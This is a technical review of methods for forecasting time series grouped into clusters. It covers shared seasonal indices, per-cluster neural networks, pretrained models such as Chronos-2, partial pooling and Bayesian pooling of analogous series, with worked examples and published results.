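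Units in a cluster can share only their initial seasonal indices, so that they start with the same pattern and each then adjusts it to its own sales. *A new taxonomy for vector exponential smoothing* (Svetunkov, Chen and Boylan, 2023) includes this option in a family of models where units can share the smoothing fractions, the initial values, the level, trend or seasonal components themselves, or any combination of these.

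Chen and colleagues compared these models with separate exponential smoothing models on monthly sales of Walmart departments. The data included 57 seasonal series in seven groups. With 51 months of history, the median error relative to a naive forecast was 0.924 for the separate models and 0.888 for the shared ones. With 24 months, the errors were 1.003 and 0.974, respectively. Chen and colleagues had expected sharing to help more with shorter histories, but for the seasonal series it reduced the median error by about 3% with short histories and 4% with long ones.

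They also tested forecast intervals that should contain the outcome 95% of the time, this time including some series without seasonality. With short histories, the separate models' intervals contained the outcome only 89% of the time, compared with 97% for the shared models. But the shared models' intervals were about six times as wide, so they are of limited use for deciding how much stock to hold.

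For six of the seven seasonal groups, the automatic selection procedure chose common smoothing fractions and common initial indices, but let each series develop its own pattern afterwards. The seventh group kept a common pattern throughout. Permanently common components could also be too restrictive in simulations. However, the Walmart series were totals for whole departments, which Chen and colleagues used partly to avoid months without sales. Sales of a single product in one shop show its seasonal pattern much less clearly, so its forecasts may be better if its pattern stays close to the group's for longer.

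## Training one model per cluster and applying it to each unit's own history

With a group seasonal index, the units in a cluster share one component of a model and have their own estimates of the rest. They can also share a whole model, which takes each unit's own history as input and produces that unit's forecast.

### One rule, different forecasts

As when forming clusters, the forecaster first divides each series by its own scale, usually its average. If $s_i$ is the scale of unit $i$ and $f$ is the cluster's model, which reads the last $p$ values, the forecast is

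$$\hat y_{i,t+1}=s_i\,f\!\left(\frac{y_{i,t}}{s_i},\ldots,\frac{y_{i,t-p+1}}{s_i}\right)$$

Suppose training gives the rule "0.3, plus 0.5 times last week, plus 0.2 times the week before", applied to sales divided by the shop's average. A small shop that averages 10 items a week sold 10 two weeks ago and 12 last week. Its scaled values are 1.0 and 1.2, so the rule gives 1.1, or 11 items. A large shop that averages 1,000 sold 900 and then 800. Its scaled values are 0.9 and 0.8, so the rule gives 0.88, or 880 items. Both forecasts use the same three parameters, but the small shop's is above its average and the large shop's is below.

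In the original units, this rule's forecast is $0.3s_i+0.5y_{i,t}+0.2y_{i,t-1}$, so 30% of any error in the scale goes into next week's forecast. The share grows for later weeks, because when each forecast is fed back in to produce the next, the forecasts gradually approach $s_i$. For a shop that has been open for only four weeks and whose true average is 10 items, the estimated scale will typically be off by 1.6 items, and so will the long-range forecasts.

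A scale can also be out of date. If a shop averaged 10 items a week over its history but now sells 20, the rule forecasts 17 for next week, and its later forecasts drift back towards 10. A scale based on the last eight weeks would give the right forecast, 20, but with more noise.

Series with many zeros cause worse problems. A product that sells a single item in one week out of ten has a scale of 0.1, so a week with a sale becomes 10 after scaling. If last week had a sale and the week before didn't, the forecast is 0.53 items, more than five times too high. The product also distorts the rule for the other series in the cluster. Its scaled sales have a variance of 9, compared with about 0.1 for a typical shop selling 10 items a week, so its errors count about 90 times as much in a least-squares fit. A product that hasn't sold anything yet has a scale of zero, so its sales can't be scaled by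 division.

Scaling also discards information. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of road lanes, where occupancy can't exceed 1. A lane that is almost full can hardly get fuller, but after scaling it may look like a half-empty one. They compared versions of a neural network with and without scaling on their benchmark collections. Scaling reduced the average MASE by 5% but raised the plain absolute error by 2%. When the network also received each series' scale as an extra input, the MASE reduction remained 5% and the absolute error was slightly lower than without scaling. Adding the scale as an input seems a simple precaution when all the series have the same units.

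### Early versions

In 1999, Maharaj and Inder formed clusters with a procedure based on a hypothesis test, pooled the series within each cluster, and forecast from the pooled data. They concluded from simulations that the method performed reasonably well.

A variant that takes less computation trains the model on the cluster's average series instead of on all the members. In *Forecasting Method for Grouped Time Series with the Use of k-Means Algorithm*, Astakhova, Demidova and Nikulchev (2015) fit a formula to the average and then insert each member's own past values into it, so the members still get different forecasts. They tried it on 22 Russian economic indicators.

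This variant has a weakness because an average is less noisy than its members. Suppose each series consists of a common signal, with a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next, plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal. In the average of many such series, the noise disappears, and the best rule is to carry forward 90% of the latest deviation from normal. For a single member, half the variance is noise, so the best rule carries forward only 45%. A rule learned from the average would therefore carry too much noise into each member's forecast, a problem avoided by training on the members' own histories.

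### Recurrent networks for each cluster

In *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl applied long short-term memory (LSTM) networks to this problem. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a series in order and carries forward an internal state summarising what came before. All series in a cluster share the network's parameters, but each has its own state.

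The procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate 18 features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and cluster the series on them.
2. Take the logarithm of every value, adding one first if the series contains zeros.
3. Estimate a fixed seasonal pattern from each series' own history and subtract it.
4. Cut each series into overlapping windows with an input part and an output part, and subtract the trend level at the end of the input part from every value in the window.
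5. Train one network per cluster to predict the output parts from the input parts. To make a forecast, run the network on the latest window and reverse the earlier steps.

Subtracting a number's logarithm has the same effect as dividing by the number, so step 4 gives every window its own up-to-date scale. This avoids the problem of the shop that has grown from 10 items to 20. Step 3, however, loses the main benefit of a group seasonal index, because each unit's seasonal pattern is estimated from only its own few years. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that it may be better to skip step 3 when individual series are too short or noisy.

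The clustering algorithm, Snob, chooses the number of clusters by finding the shortest message that describes first the clusters and then the data given the clusters. An extra cluster lengthens the first part, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the second part by more.

The test data for the method come from two competitions. CIF2016 has 72 monthly series, 24 from banking and 48 artificial. NN5 has two years of daily withdrawals from 111 British cash machines, and the task is to forecast the next 56 days. The table compares the clustered networks with a single network for all series and with exponential smoothing fitted to each series separately.

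| | CIF2016, sMAPE | CIF2016, MASE | NN5, sMAPE | NN5, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network per cluster | 10.53% | 0.89 | 21.66% | 0.94 |
| One network for all series | 10.69% | 0.83 | 23.46% | 0.96 |
| Separate exponential smoothing | 11.87% | 0.84 | 21.46% | 0.86 |

On CIF2016, the clustered networks had a lower average sMAPE than any competition entry, including the winner, which scored 10.83%. But they were hardly better than the single network on sMAPE and were worse on MASE, and the difference between the networks was not statistically significant (p = 0.80).

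Similarity may explain little of even this small gain. Some CIF2016 series have only 23 observations, so the single network took only seven months of data as input at a time. Bandara and colleagues also tried splitting the series only by the forecast horizon the competition required, which allowed the network for the longer series to take 15 months as input. The error with this split was 10.61%. When they repeated the test from several starting dates, the error was 9.80% for the split by horizon, 9.95% for the feature clusters and 11.10% for the single network.

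The NN5 results are better evidence for clustering, since the difference between the two kinds of network was highly significant. The difference shrank from 1.8 percentage points to 0.5 with several starting dates. Exponential smoothing fitted separately to each cash machine was still more accurate than either kind of network, perhaps because two years of daily data is enough to fit a simple model.

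### Clustering as extra complexity

Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that a single function can reproduce any set of local forecasts. A panel contains a finite number of histories, so the function can be a table that pairs each history with its local forecast. This would fail only if two identical histories had different forecasts, but a local method always gives identical histories the same forecast.

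Ordinary regression has no such guarantee. If the only input is the temperature, one function can't predict sales of both ice cream and umbrellas, because the two sell differently at the same temperature. In time-series forecasting, each product's past sales help identify what kind of product it is.

A shared model works only if it uses enough of each unit's past. Suppose two shops have each had two average weeks, but one doubles its sales every Christmas and the other closes. A model that uses only those two weeks must give both shops the same scaled forecast, but with a full year of history it can forecast them differently. A global model may therefore need a longer memory than the local models it replaces. For 617 monthly series from the M1 competition, a single linear rule that used the last 25 months was more accurate than leading local methods. It had 25 parameters, compared with about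 1,600 for separate ARIMA models. Increasing the memory from 12 months to 13 improved accuracy by almost 30%.

Clustering can also separate the two shops by giving them different models. Montero-Manso and Hyndman count this among the ways to make a global model more complex, along with a longer memory, extra inputs and a more flexible type of model. More complexity lets the model fit the past better but increases the risk of overfitting.

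They express the trade-off as an upper limit on future error. Suppose there are $m$ independent units, each with the equivalent of $N$ independent observations, and $K$ equally large clusters fixed in advance. If each cluster's model comes from a list of $H$ candidates, and errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$E_{\text{future}}<E_{\text{past}}+\sqrt{\frac{K\log H+\log(2/\delta)}{2Nm}}$$

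With 1,000 units, 50 observations each, a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.013 for one global model, 0.038 for ten clusters and 0.37 for separate models. By this standard, ten clusters are better than one global model if they reduce the past error by more than about 0.024. These figures are too pessimistic for practical use because the formula allows for the worst possible data. The formula also assumes that the forecaster didn't use the data to form the clusters. Choosing among all possible groupings adds so much complexity that the limit becomes meaningless, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman don't cover that case.

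If clustering helps by adding complexity, even random clusters should sometimes help. Montero-Manso and Hyndman split the 48,000 monthly series of the M4 competition into ten random groups and fitted a linear rule to each. The forecasts were more accurate than those from a single linear rule or from the local methods. A gain over one global model is therefore weak evidence that the clusters group similar series. A test of a clustering method should also include random clusters of the same sizes.

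Extra inputs can replace clusters too. In another test, Montero-Manso and Hyndman combined all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, and forecast one step ahead. Fitting a separate model for each frequency reduced the MASE from 0.928 to 0.856 for a linear rule and from 0.815 to 0.763 for a neural network. A single network that received the frequency and other features as inputs scored 0.760, slightly better than the separate networks for each frequency and about the same as separate ARIMA models, which scored 0.762. Montero-Manso and Hyndman expect clustering to help less as general-purpose models improve.

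### Averaging over several clusterings

A series near the boundary between two clusters may end up with the wrong model. Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, reduce this risk by clustering the series six times, first into two clusters, then three, and so on up to seven. Each time, they train one model per cluster. They then average the six forecasts for each series, so the final forecast depends less on any one cluster assignment.

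Godahewa and colleagues tested three types of model on eight collections of series. The simplest was pooled regression, a linear rule like the one in the shop example. The table shows its average sMAPE with k-means clusters based on features, with random clusters, and without clusters.

| | Local model | One pooled regression | One set of k-means clusters | Average over k-means clusterings | Average over random clusterings |
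|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3, monthly | 14.14 | 14.36 | 14.29 | 13.91 | 14.27 |
| M4, monthly | 13.53 | 13.77 | 13.30 | 13.00 | 13.73 |
| CIF2016 | 12.18 | 12.86 | 12.24 | 12.33 | 12.64 |
| Electricity, half-hourly | 36.20 | 39.81 | 39.74 | 39.71 | 39.80 |
| Electricity, monthly | 26.49 | 24.08 | 24.24 | 24.06 | 24.07 |
| Wikipedia page views | 52.54 | 131.90 | 90.00 | 91.48 | 128.56 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 15.07 | 15.86 | 15.34 | 15.16 | 15.79 |
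| Hospital products | 17.46 | 17.56 | 17.82 | 17.43 | 17.59 |

The local model is exponential smoothing, except for the half-hourly data, where Godahewa and colleagues used a method that handles several seasonal patterns. Averaging over k-means clusterings improved on the single regression in all eight collections, although two of the gains were negligible. Random clusters helped much less, so the similarity of the series seems to matter for this simple model. Still, the averaged forecasts beat the local model in only four collections.

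The results were weaker for recurrent networks, which can already adapt to different kinds of series. Averaging over k-means clusterings reduced the sMAPE by an average of 2.3% across the eight collections, compared with 1.1% for random clusterings. About half the benefit therefore came from averaging and added complexity rather than from grouping similar series. A single set of k-means clusters reduced the sMAPE by only 0.2%.

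Godahewa and colleagues conclude that clustering helps with heterogeneous collections, and that a single model works best when the series are alike, as in the Wikipedia data. Their results for recurrent networks fit this conclusion, since clustering slightly increased the error on Wikipedia. But clustering helped pooled regression more on Wikipedia than on any other dataset. How much clustering helps seems to depend on the model as well as on the series.

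Averaging with local forecasts often reduced error more than clustering did. On the M3 data, the single recurrent network had an error of 14.82%, and averaging over k-means clusterings lowered it to 14.33%. Averaging the single network's forecasts with those of exponential smoothing and ARIMA gave 13.54%. Replacing the single network with the clustered networks in that combination lowered the error only to 13.46%. In seven of the eight collections, clustering changed the combined forecast's error by 0.15 percentage points or less.

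The extra computation is modest. For 997 series of Wikipedia page views, the single recurrent network took 68 minutes and the clustered average took 109. Pooled regression took less than half a minute with or without clustering.

### One forecasting method per cluster

Alternatively, the units in a cluster can share only the choice of method. Vangumalli and colleagues found that this could reduce the average error on 645 yearly series, but they picked each cluster's method after seeing the outcomes.

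The detailed results from Vangumalli and colleagues give a better reason to think that clusters can help. They formed the clusters without using the last six years of each series, so the clusters couldn't reflect the outcomes. The table shows how two of the competition's methods performed in three of these clusters.

| | Series | Robust-Trend | Damped exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 180 | 20.0% | 21.8% |
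| Cluster 2 | 276 | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| Cluster 3 | 189 | 19.8% | 12.7% |
| All series | 645 | 17.8% | 17.4% |

The two methods are about equally accurate overall, but Robust-Trend is better in the first two clusters and far worse in the third. A gap of seven points across 189 series is unlikely to be due to chance. But in the third cluster, the best method scored 12.65% and damped smoothing 12.66%, so choosing the best method over damped smoothing there probably brought no lasting gain.

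How the clusters were formed made little difference. Five sets of clusters from three algorithms gave errors between 15.40% and 15.75%, compared with 16.42% for the best single method. Even with only two clusters, the error was 15.63%.

Teraoka's thesis found that choosing one method per cluster beat both choosing one per series and using one for the whole collection. Vangumalli and colleagues didn't test choosing a method for each series, but they cite Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), who found that doing so works best within subgroups such as trended or seasonal series, and when the same methods keep doing well over time. The second condition also applies to clusters, because if damped smoothing suits the third cluster only in some years, the method that did best there last year is a poor guide to which will do best next year.

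### Pretrained models

Until recently, forecasters trained a global model on the panel they wanted to forecast. Some trained one model per cluster, as several M5 entrants did for stores or departments. A pretrained forecasting model has already been trained on a large and varied collection of series, and forecasters apply it to new series without further training. It is an extreme case of a global model, since the same parameters are used for shops, hospitals and power stations.

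Most pretrained models process one series at a time. Clustering doesn't change their forecasts unless the forecaster trains the model further on each cluster, because each forecast depends only on that series' own history and the model's fixed parameters. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) introduced an Amazon model that can process a group of series together. The paper compared ten pretrained models, and only Chronos-2 could learn from related series in this way. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, while Moirai 2.0, which processes series separately, has 36 million.

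Chronos-2 cuts each series into short stretches of time and processes them in two alternating kinds of layer. One combines information from different times within a series, and the other, called group attention, combines information from different series at the same time. The forecaster gives each series a group number, and information passes only between series with the same number. The model can therefore use similar products' sales from last December to forecast a product that has been on sale for six months. The forecaster can change the clusters by changing the numbers, without retraining the model.

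The model still has to put series on a common scale. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of each series, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a function that compresses large values:

$$\tilde y_t=\sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{y_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the product that sells one item in one week out of ten, a week with a sale becomes 1.8 instead of 10, so rare sales are much less disruptive. The mean and standard deviation of a very short history are still just as unreliable.

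The extended study, *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), tested the model with and without group attention. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, group attention raised the average improvement over a seasonal naive forecast by 4.1 percentage points. That gain overstates the value of related series, because 68 of the tasks involve several linked variables or outside information such as promotions, which the model also reads through group attention. Group attention also helped on two other benchmarks that consist mainly of single series without such information, especially on the one with short histories. This agrees with the older argument that a unit gains most from pooling when its own data are scarce.

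The test closest to conventional clustering used 110 components of the German consumer price index. When Chronos-2 was given each component alone, it was about as accurate as separate ARIMA and exponential smoothing models. When it was given components together within broad categories, such as food and non-alcoholic drinks, it was significantly more accurate than both at forecasting 3 and 12 months ahead. So grouping can still help a pretrained model. But this comparison doesn't show that the categories were the right groups. Random groups, or all 110 components together, might have worked as well, and the random clusters in the earlier studies are a good reason to check.

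Pretrained models more clearly weaken the practical case for clustering, because a forecaster with thousands of series no longer needs clusters just to avoid fitting thousands of models. Chronos-2 takes 0.8 seconds to forecast 100 series on a mid-range graphics processor. At that rate, the 30,490 series of the M5 competition would take about four minutes. On the 100-task benchmark, it was also more accurate on average than models trained for each task.

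Further training on the forecaster's own data can still help a great deal. Ansari and colleagues applied Chronos-2 to the flow of 1,582 German rivers and streams, where a perfect score was 1. Without further training, its median score was 0.68, compared with 0.90 for a group of specialised neural networks. After further training on the river data, it matched them. Chronos-2 was tuned as a single model for all the rivers, so the result supports tuning to a collection but not necessarily to each cluster. Tuning separately for mountain and lowland rivers, for example, would give each version less data, and a model with 120 million parameters has little need for the complexity that clusters add. Separate tuning could still help if the two kinds of river respond differently to rain in ways that can't be inferred from their recent flow.

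## What the cluster forecast loses about a unit, and how it can be restored

Mapping a cluster's model back to a unit replaces some of the unit's own detail with what is typical of the cluster. A retailer can often accept this, but not if the lost detail is the week a shop's promotion starts. The table compares three of the methods described so far.

| Detail of the unit | Total divided by shares | Group seasonal index | Shared model applied to the unit's history |
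|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Lost if the shares are fixed | Kept | Kept if the model's memory is long enough |
| Response to price or promotion | Lost | Lost, unless the forecaster models it separately | Cluster's average response, unless the memory includes earlier promotions |
| Sudden change of level | Appears only once the shares change | Kept, after a delay | Kept, after a delay |
| Timing of peaks | Cluster's timing | Cluster's timing | Kept if the memory covers a year |
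| Zeros | Become small positive forecasts | Become small positive forecasts | Usually become small positive forecasts |
| Spread | Far too narrow | Measurable from the unit's own errors | Measurable from the unit's own errors |

If the units share only the choice of forecasting method, each unit keeps whatever details that method can represent, but its parameter estimates are as noisy as in any other local model.

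### Changes that don't show in the total

Suppose a cluster consists of 100 bakeries whose weekly sales are independent, each with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 50. Their total then has a mean of 10,000 loaves and a standard deviation of 500. If one bakery's sales double because a competitor closes, the extra 100 loaves are two standard deviations of that bakery's sales but only 0.2 standard deviations of the total. After four weeks at the new level, the increase is four standard errors of the bakery's four-week average but only 0.4 standard errors of the total's.

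Qin and Qu (2026), in *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data*, study a related problem in series that switch between distinct states such as growth and recession. They show mathematically and in simulations that adding up the units' series can greatly weaken the signs of a switch. Their models use the separate series and allow groups of units to behave differently.

Promotions can disappear from the total too. If one bakery doubles its sales with a promotion, the total rises by 1%, or not at all if the customers come from other bakeries in the cluster. When many bakeries run the same promotion at different times, the total doesn't show when each bakery's sales rise. For example, if half the bakeries double their sales in the first week of a month and the other half in the second, the total is 15,000 in both weeks. Equal shares give every bakery a forecast of 150 for each week, when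 it will sell 200 in one and 100 in the other.

A group seasonal index avoids some of these errors, but a promotion can wrongly raise the estimated level. Suppose exponential smoothing moves the level by 30% of the latest error. If a bakery is forecast to sell 100 loaves a week but sells 200 during a one-week promotion, the forecast for the next week rises to 130, although sales will probably return to 100.

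Forecasters sometimes know in advance that a unit will sell nothing. If a bakery that usually sells 100 of its cluster's 10,000 loaves is going to close for a week of repairs, the forecast of the total should fall by 1%, to 9,900. Splitting that total according to the usual shares still gives the closed bakery 99 loaves. A forecaster can correct this by hand for one bakery, but needs a systematic record of closures to correct it for thousands.

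### Intervals for a single unit

The loss of spread is the easiest to calculate. Each bakery's sales have a standard deviation of 50% of their mean, but for total sales the figure is only 5%, because the bakeries' independent ups and downs largely cancel. A 95% interval for the total runs from 9,020 to 10,980 loaves. Dividing both ends by 100 gives each bakery an interval of 90 to 110, but the correct interval is 2 to 198, ten times as wide. If sales are normally distributed, the divided interval contains a bakery's actual sales only 16% of the time.

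Correlation between the units reduces the problem. For $n$ equal units whose sales all have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the divided interval is too narrow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

For 100 bakeries, this is 10 if $\rho=0$, 3.0 if $\rho=0.1$ and 1.4 if $\rho=0.5$.

When units differ in size, the small ones get the worst intervals. In the earlier example, three shops sell an average of 10, 100 and 1,000 items a week, with variances equal to their means. A 95% interval for their total is 1,110 plus or minus 65. Dividing that margin by each shop's share of sales gives the largest shop a margin of 59 items, close to the correct 62, but gives the smallest 0.6 instead of 6.2.

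The forecaster can restore the spread by making forecasts for past weeks, mapping them back to the units, and measuring how far they were from what each unit sold. A standard deviation estimated from eight weekly errors is typically off by about a quarter, so it helps to pool the errors across similar units. One hundred similar bakeries supply 800 errors in the same eight weeks, which reduces the typical error in the estimate to 2% or 3% if the errors are independent.

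An interval based on pooled errors is still too narrow for a bakery with unusually erratic sales. Units of different sizes also shouldn't share a percentage error, because random variation is about 32% of weekly sales for the shop selling 10 items and 3% for the shop selling 1,000. Zambon and colleagues restore the spread another way, by drawing a total at random and then splitting it at random among the units.

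### Partial pooling

Restoring a unit's own trend, level or seasonal peak is harder, because the unit's data may be too noisy to reveal them. Partial pooling deals with this by shrinking the unit's own estimate towards the cluster's. If $\hat\theta_i$ is the unit's own estimate and $\bar\theta$ is the cluster's average, the combined estimate is

$$w_i\hat\theta_i+(1-w_i)\bar\theta,\qquad w_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_i}$$

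Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across units, and $v_i$ is the variance of the error in the unit's own estimate. If that estimate is an average of $T$ independent observations with noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, then $v_i=\sigma_i^2/T$. Pesaran and colleagues derive a more general weight for regressions with several predictors, which reduces to this one when each unit has only an average level to estimate.

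For example, the true Christmas factors in a cluster of shops might average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so $\tau^2=0.04$. If a shop sells 10 items in a normal week, its own estimate has an estimation variance of 0.15 after one Christmas and gets a weight of 0.04/0.19, or 21%. If that estimate is 1.9, partial pooling gives 1.58. After ten Christmases, the estimation variance is 0.015 and the weight is 73%, so an estimate of 1.9 becomes 1.79.

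The table shows the expected squared error of the Christmas factor, assuming that the cluster's average is known exactly.

| Christmases observed | Weight on own estimate | Own estimate | Cluster's average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 52% | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.011 |

Partial pooling, which mixes the shop's own estimate with the cluster's average, helps most after about four Christmases, when the two are about equally good and mixing them halves the error. With very little data it is only slightly better than the cluster's average, and with a lot of data only slightly better than the shop's own estimate.

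These figures are averages over all the shops, and partial pooling can be less accurate for an unusual shop. A shop with a true factor of 1.1 has an expected squared error of 0.045 after four Christmases with partial pooling, compared with 0.028 for an estimate from its own data alone. Good clusters reduce this problem. In the earlier example, 40 high-street shops had a factor of 1.6 and ten shops among offices had a factor of 1.1, which gives the same variance of 0.04. If the forecaster knew the locations and pulled each shop's estimate towards the average for its own kind, nearly all the error would disappear. Partial pooling can therefore make up for imperfect clusters, but it is less accurate than finding the right ones.

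The forecaster also has to estimate $\tau^2$. The estimated factors vary more than the true ones because they include noise. After one Christmas, the variance of the estimated factors should be about 0.19, and subtracting the noise variance of 0.15 leaves 0.04 as the estimate of $\tau^2$. This works well with hundreds of shops. With only four, the variance of the estimated factors would typically be off by 0.16, so the subtraction could easily give a negative number.

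The empirical Bayes formula that Pesaran and colleagues use doesn't subtract the noise. In the example, this raises the weight on the shop's own estimate after one Christmas from 21% to 56%, and the expected squared error from 0.032 to 0.055. That is still far better than the shop's own estimate but worse than the cluster's average. After ten Christmases the omission makes almost no difference.

### Pooled, separate and combined forecasts in panels

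Econometricians have studied the same choice for panels of regions, firms and prices. In the simplest case, where each unit varies around a constant average, a separate forecast has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1+1/T)$ and a pooled forecast one of $\sigma^2+\tau^2$ if there are many units. Pooling is therefore better when

$$T<\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

For the shops' Christmas factors, this means fewer than 3.75 Christmases. Pesaran and colleagues prove a general version for regressions with many units. The forecast error from estimating separate models shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the history, but the error from ignoring differences between units remains however many units and periods there are. With long enough histories, separate forecasts are therefore at least as accurate on average as pooled ones.

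The break-even length also depends on the conditions in the period to be forecast. Suppose there is one predictor, currently $d$ standard deviations from its average. If the units' levels differ with variance $\tau_a^2$ and their responses to the predictor differ independently with variance $\tau_b^2$, the two costs are approximately

$$\text{separate: }\frac{\sigma^2}{T}(1+d^2)\qquad\text{pooled: }\tau_a^2+d^2\tau_b^2$$

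With 20 periods, $\sigma^2=1$, $\tau_a^2=0.1$ and $\tau_b^2=0.02$, the separate model is better when the predictor is at its average, adding 0.05 to the expected squared error compared with 0.10 for pooling. When the predictor is two standard deviations from its average, pooling is better, adding 0.18 compared with 0.25 for the separate model. This could explain why pooling improved Pesaran and colleagues' house-price forecasts overall, but not when the predictors were close to their usual values.

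Pooling works less well for some units if the units that respond most strongly also supply most of the evidence. Suppose a promotion raises sales by 100% in half the bakeries and by 20% in the other half. If the responsive bakeries ran nine tenths of the past promotions, the pooled estimate of the effect is 92%, far above the average of 60% and even further above the 20% effect in the other bakeries. Pesaran and colleagues call this correlated heterogeneity and point out that it always occurs when a model uses past values of the series and those values affect some units more strongly than others.

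In simulated panels of 100 units with histories of 20, 50 and 100 periods, pooling was best when all units had the same parameters. When only their levels differed, giving each unit its own level but common responses to the predictors worked well, an approach similar to using a group seasonal index. When the responses differed too, the most accurate methods were empirical Bayes and weighted averages of the separate and pooled forecasts.

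These combined forecasts resemble partial pooling, but they usually use one weight for the whole panel. Although a single weight can't be adjusted for units with unusually noisy data, it is more reliable than a separate weight for each unit because it is estimated from all of them. In the study of 187 consumer-price series, combinations were more accurate than the separate forecasts for 73% to 97% of the series, depending on the version, and were almost never the least accurate method. Empirical Bayes was the most accurate method for 39% of the series and never the least accurate.

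The comparison between fully separate and fully pooled forecasts is less stable. In a 2022 version of the study, Pesaran and colleagues found separate forecasts more accurate than pooled ones for 202 consumer-price series. In the later version, the separate models were the least accurate method slightly more often than the pooled model was. Combinations and shrinkage did well in both versions, which is a good reason to prefer them when it isn't clear how much the units differ.

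The 2022 version also forecast monthly returns for more than 23,000 stocks. The predictors explained less than 1% of the variation for many stocks, so ignoring differences between stocks lost little accuracy, and pooled forecasts beat separate ones. Pooling can reduce the noise in an estimated relationship, but these relationships were so weak that only a few methods, including empirical Bayes, beat a simple forecast based on past average returns for most stocks.

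Later models apply partial pooling to more of a series' behaviour. *Forecasting Related Time Series* gives each series its own autoregression, a model that forecasts from past values, and pulls the parameters towards common values. It also lets the parameters change over time, reduces the influence of outliers, and includes factors that affect many series at once. The paper applies the model to employment in 50 American states, industrial production in 16 European countries, and inflation in 17 sectors. *Improving inference and forecasting in VAR models using cross-sectional information* also clusters countries, using the data to find groups with similar dynamics, and pools within each group. It pulls parameters towards zero as well, to limit overfitting.

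### Bayesian pooling of analogous series

Retail and tax forecasters often need to respond to a recent change when a unit has almost no data from the new conditions. Duncan, Gorr and Szczypula (1993), in *Bayesian Forecasting for Seemingly Unrelated Time-Series*, developed a method for this problem that pools analogous series. These are series that move in similar ways because the same outside forces affect them, such as tax revenues in neighbouring districts.

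The method builds on the Kalman filter, a procedure that updates estimates of a series' level and trend after each observation and keeps track of their uncertainty. It has five steps:

1. Group the analogous series, and standardise each one so that differences in size don't matter.
2. Run a multi-state Kalman filter on each series. For every new value, the filter considers several explanations, such as ordinary noise, an outlier, a jump in the level or a change in the trend.
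3. Treat the values of all series in the group at one time as repeated observations of the same process, and use them to estimate the group's level and trend.
4. Combine each series' own estimates with the group's by shrinkage, relying more on the group when the series' own estimates are uncertain.
5. Extend the combined level and trend into the future, and convert the result back to the unit's original scale.

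The third step helps distinguish a real change from an outlier. Suppose a recession lowers revenue growth by five percentage points in each of 40 districts, and random variation in each district's growth has a standard deviation of five points. In a single district, the fall is one standard deviation, which could easily be chance. If the random variation is independent between districts, their average growth has a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so the same fall is more than six standard deviations.

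Duncan and colleagues tested the method on 15 years of income-tax revenue from 40 school districts in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It was more accurate than running the same filter on each district separately. The advantage was greater with shorter histories, for forecasts further ahead, and for districts more sensitive to the economic cycle. The result for shorter histories agrees with the formula for partial pooling.

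Pooling can also make forecasts worse if the series stop moving together. Lu (2018), in *Segmentation Approaches for the Identification of Analogies in a Forecasting Context*, lists three conditions for pooling from later work by Duncan and colleagues. There should be few observations suitable for extrapolation, several analogous series, and at least three observations since the last structural change. The last condition limits the method's use right after a change, especially with yearly data, where it means waiting three years.

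Bedard, Johnson and Sangrey, in *Cross-sectional State-Space Forecasting with Partial Pooling*, apply a similar idea at Amazon. They jointly estimate state-space models, the kind used in Kalman filters, for many series, partially pool the parameters, and build the result into a neural network.

### Choosing the analogous series

Two series can move together by chance for a few years, and two shops with the same attributes can behave differently. Lu therefore uses both past values and known attributes to find analogous series. For series $i$ and $j$, the combined distance is

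$$d_{ij}=(1-\omega)\,d_{ij}^{\text{attributes}}+\omega\,d_{ij}^{\text{pattern}}$$

The pattern distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two series, and both distances are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before the calculation. The procedure forms clusters with a version of k-medoids for each of eleven values of $\omega$ from 0 to 1. It sets the number of clusters by silhouette width, then selects the value of $\omega$ whose clusters best forecast the last observation in the history.

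Lu first tested this on simulated series from three groups that start out alike and later follow different trends. With little noise, the average squared error was 0.16 when pooling used both kinds of information and 0.17 when the filter ran separately on each series. With somewhat more noise, the errors were 0.59 and 0.72. But pooling did not beat the best simple method in the three noisiest of the five settings. In the noisiest, its error was 1.78, compared with 1.56 for a straight line through the first and last observations.

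The real data were yearly income-tax liabilities for 208 counties in Maryland, New York, Ohio and Oregon, with the state as the known attribute. Lu used data from 1994 to 2004 to forecast the next three years. The table shows the mean squared error on standardised data.

| | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filter for each county | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| Pooling, clusters by pattern | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
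| Pooling, clusters by state | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Pooling, clusters by both | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Straight line through first and last values | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Separate filters for each county were best one year ahead, but pooling counties by both state and past patterns reduced the error by 15% two years ahead and by 24% three years ahead. This is probably because a county's latest observations are enough to forecast the next year, while later forecasts depend more on its trend, which is harder to estimate from that county's data alone. Most of the three-year improvement came from grouping by state, since adding past patterns lowered the error only from 0.89 to 0.87.

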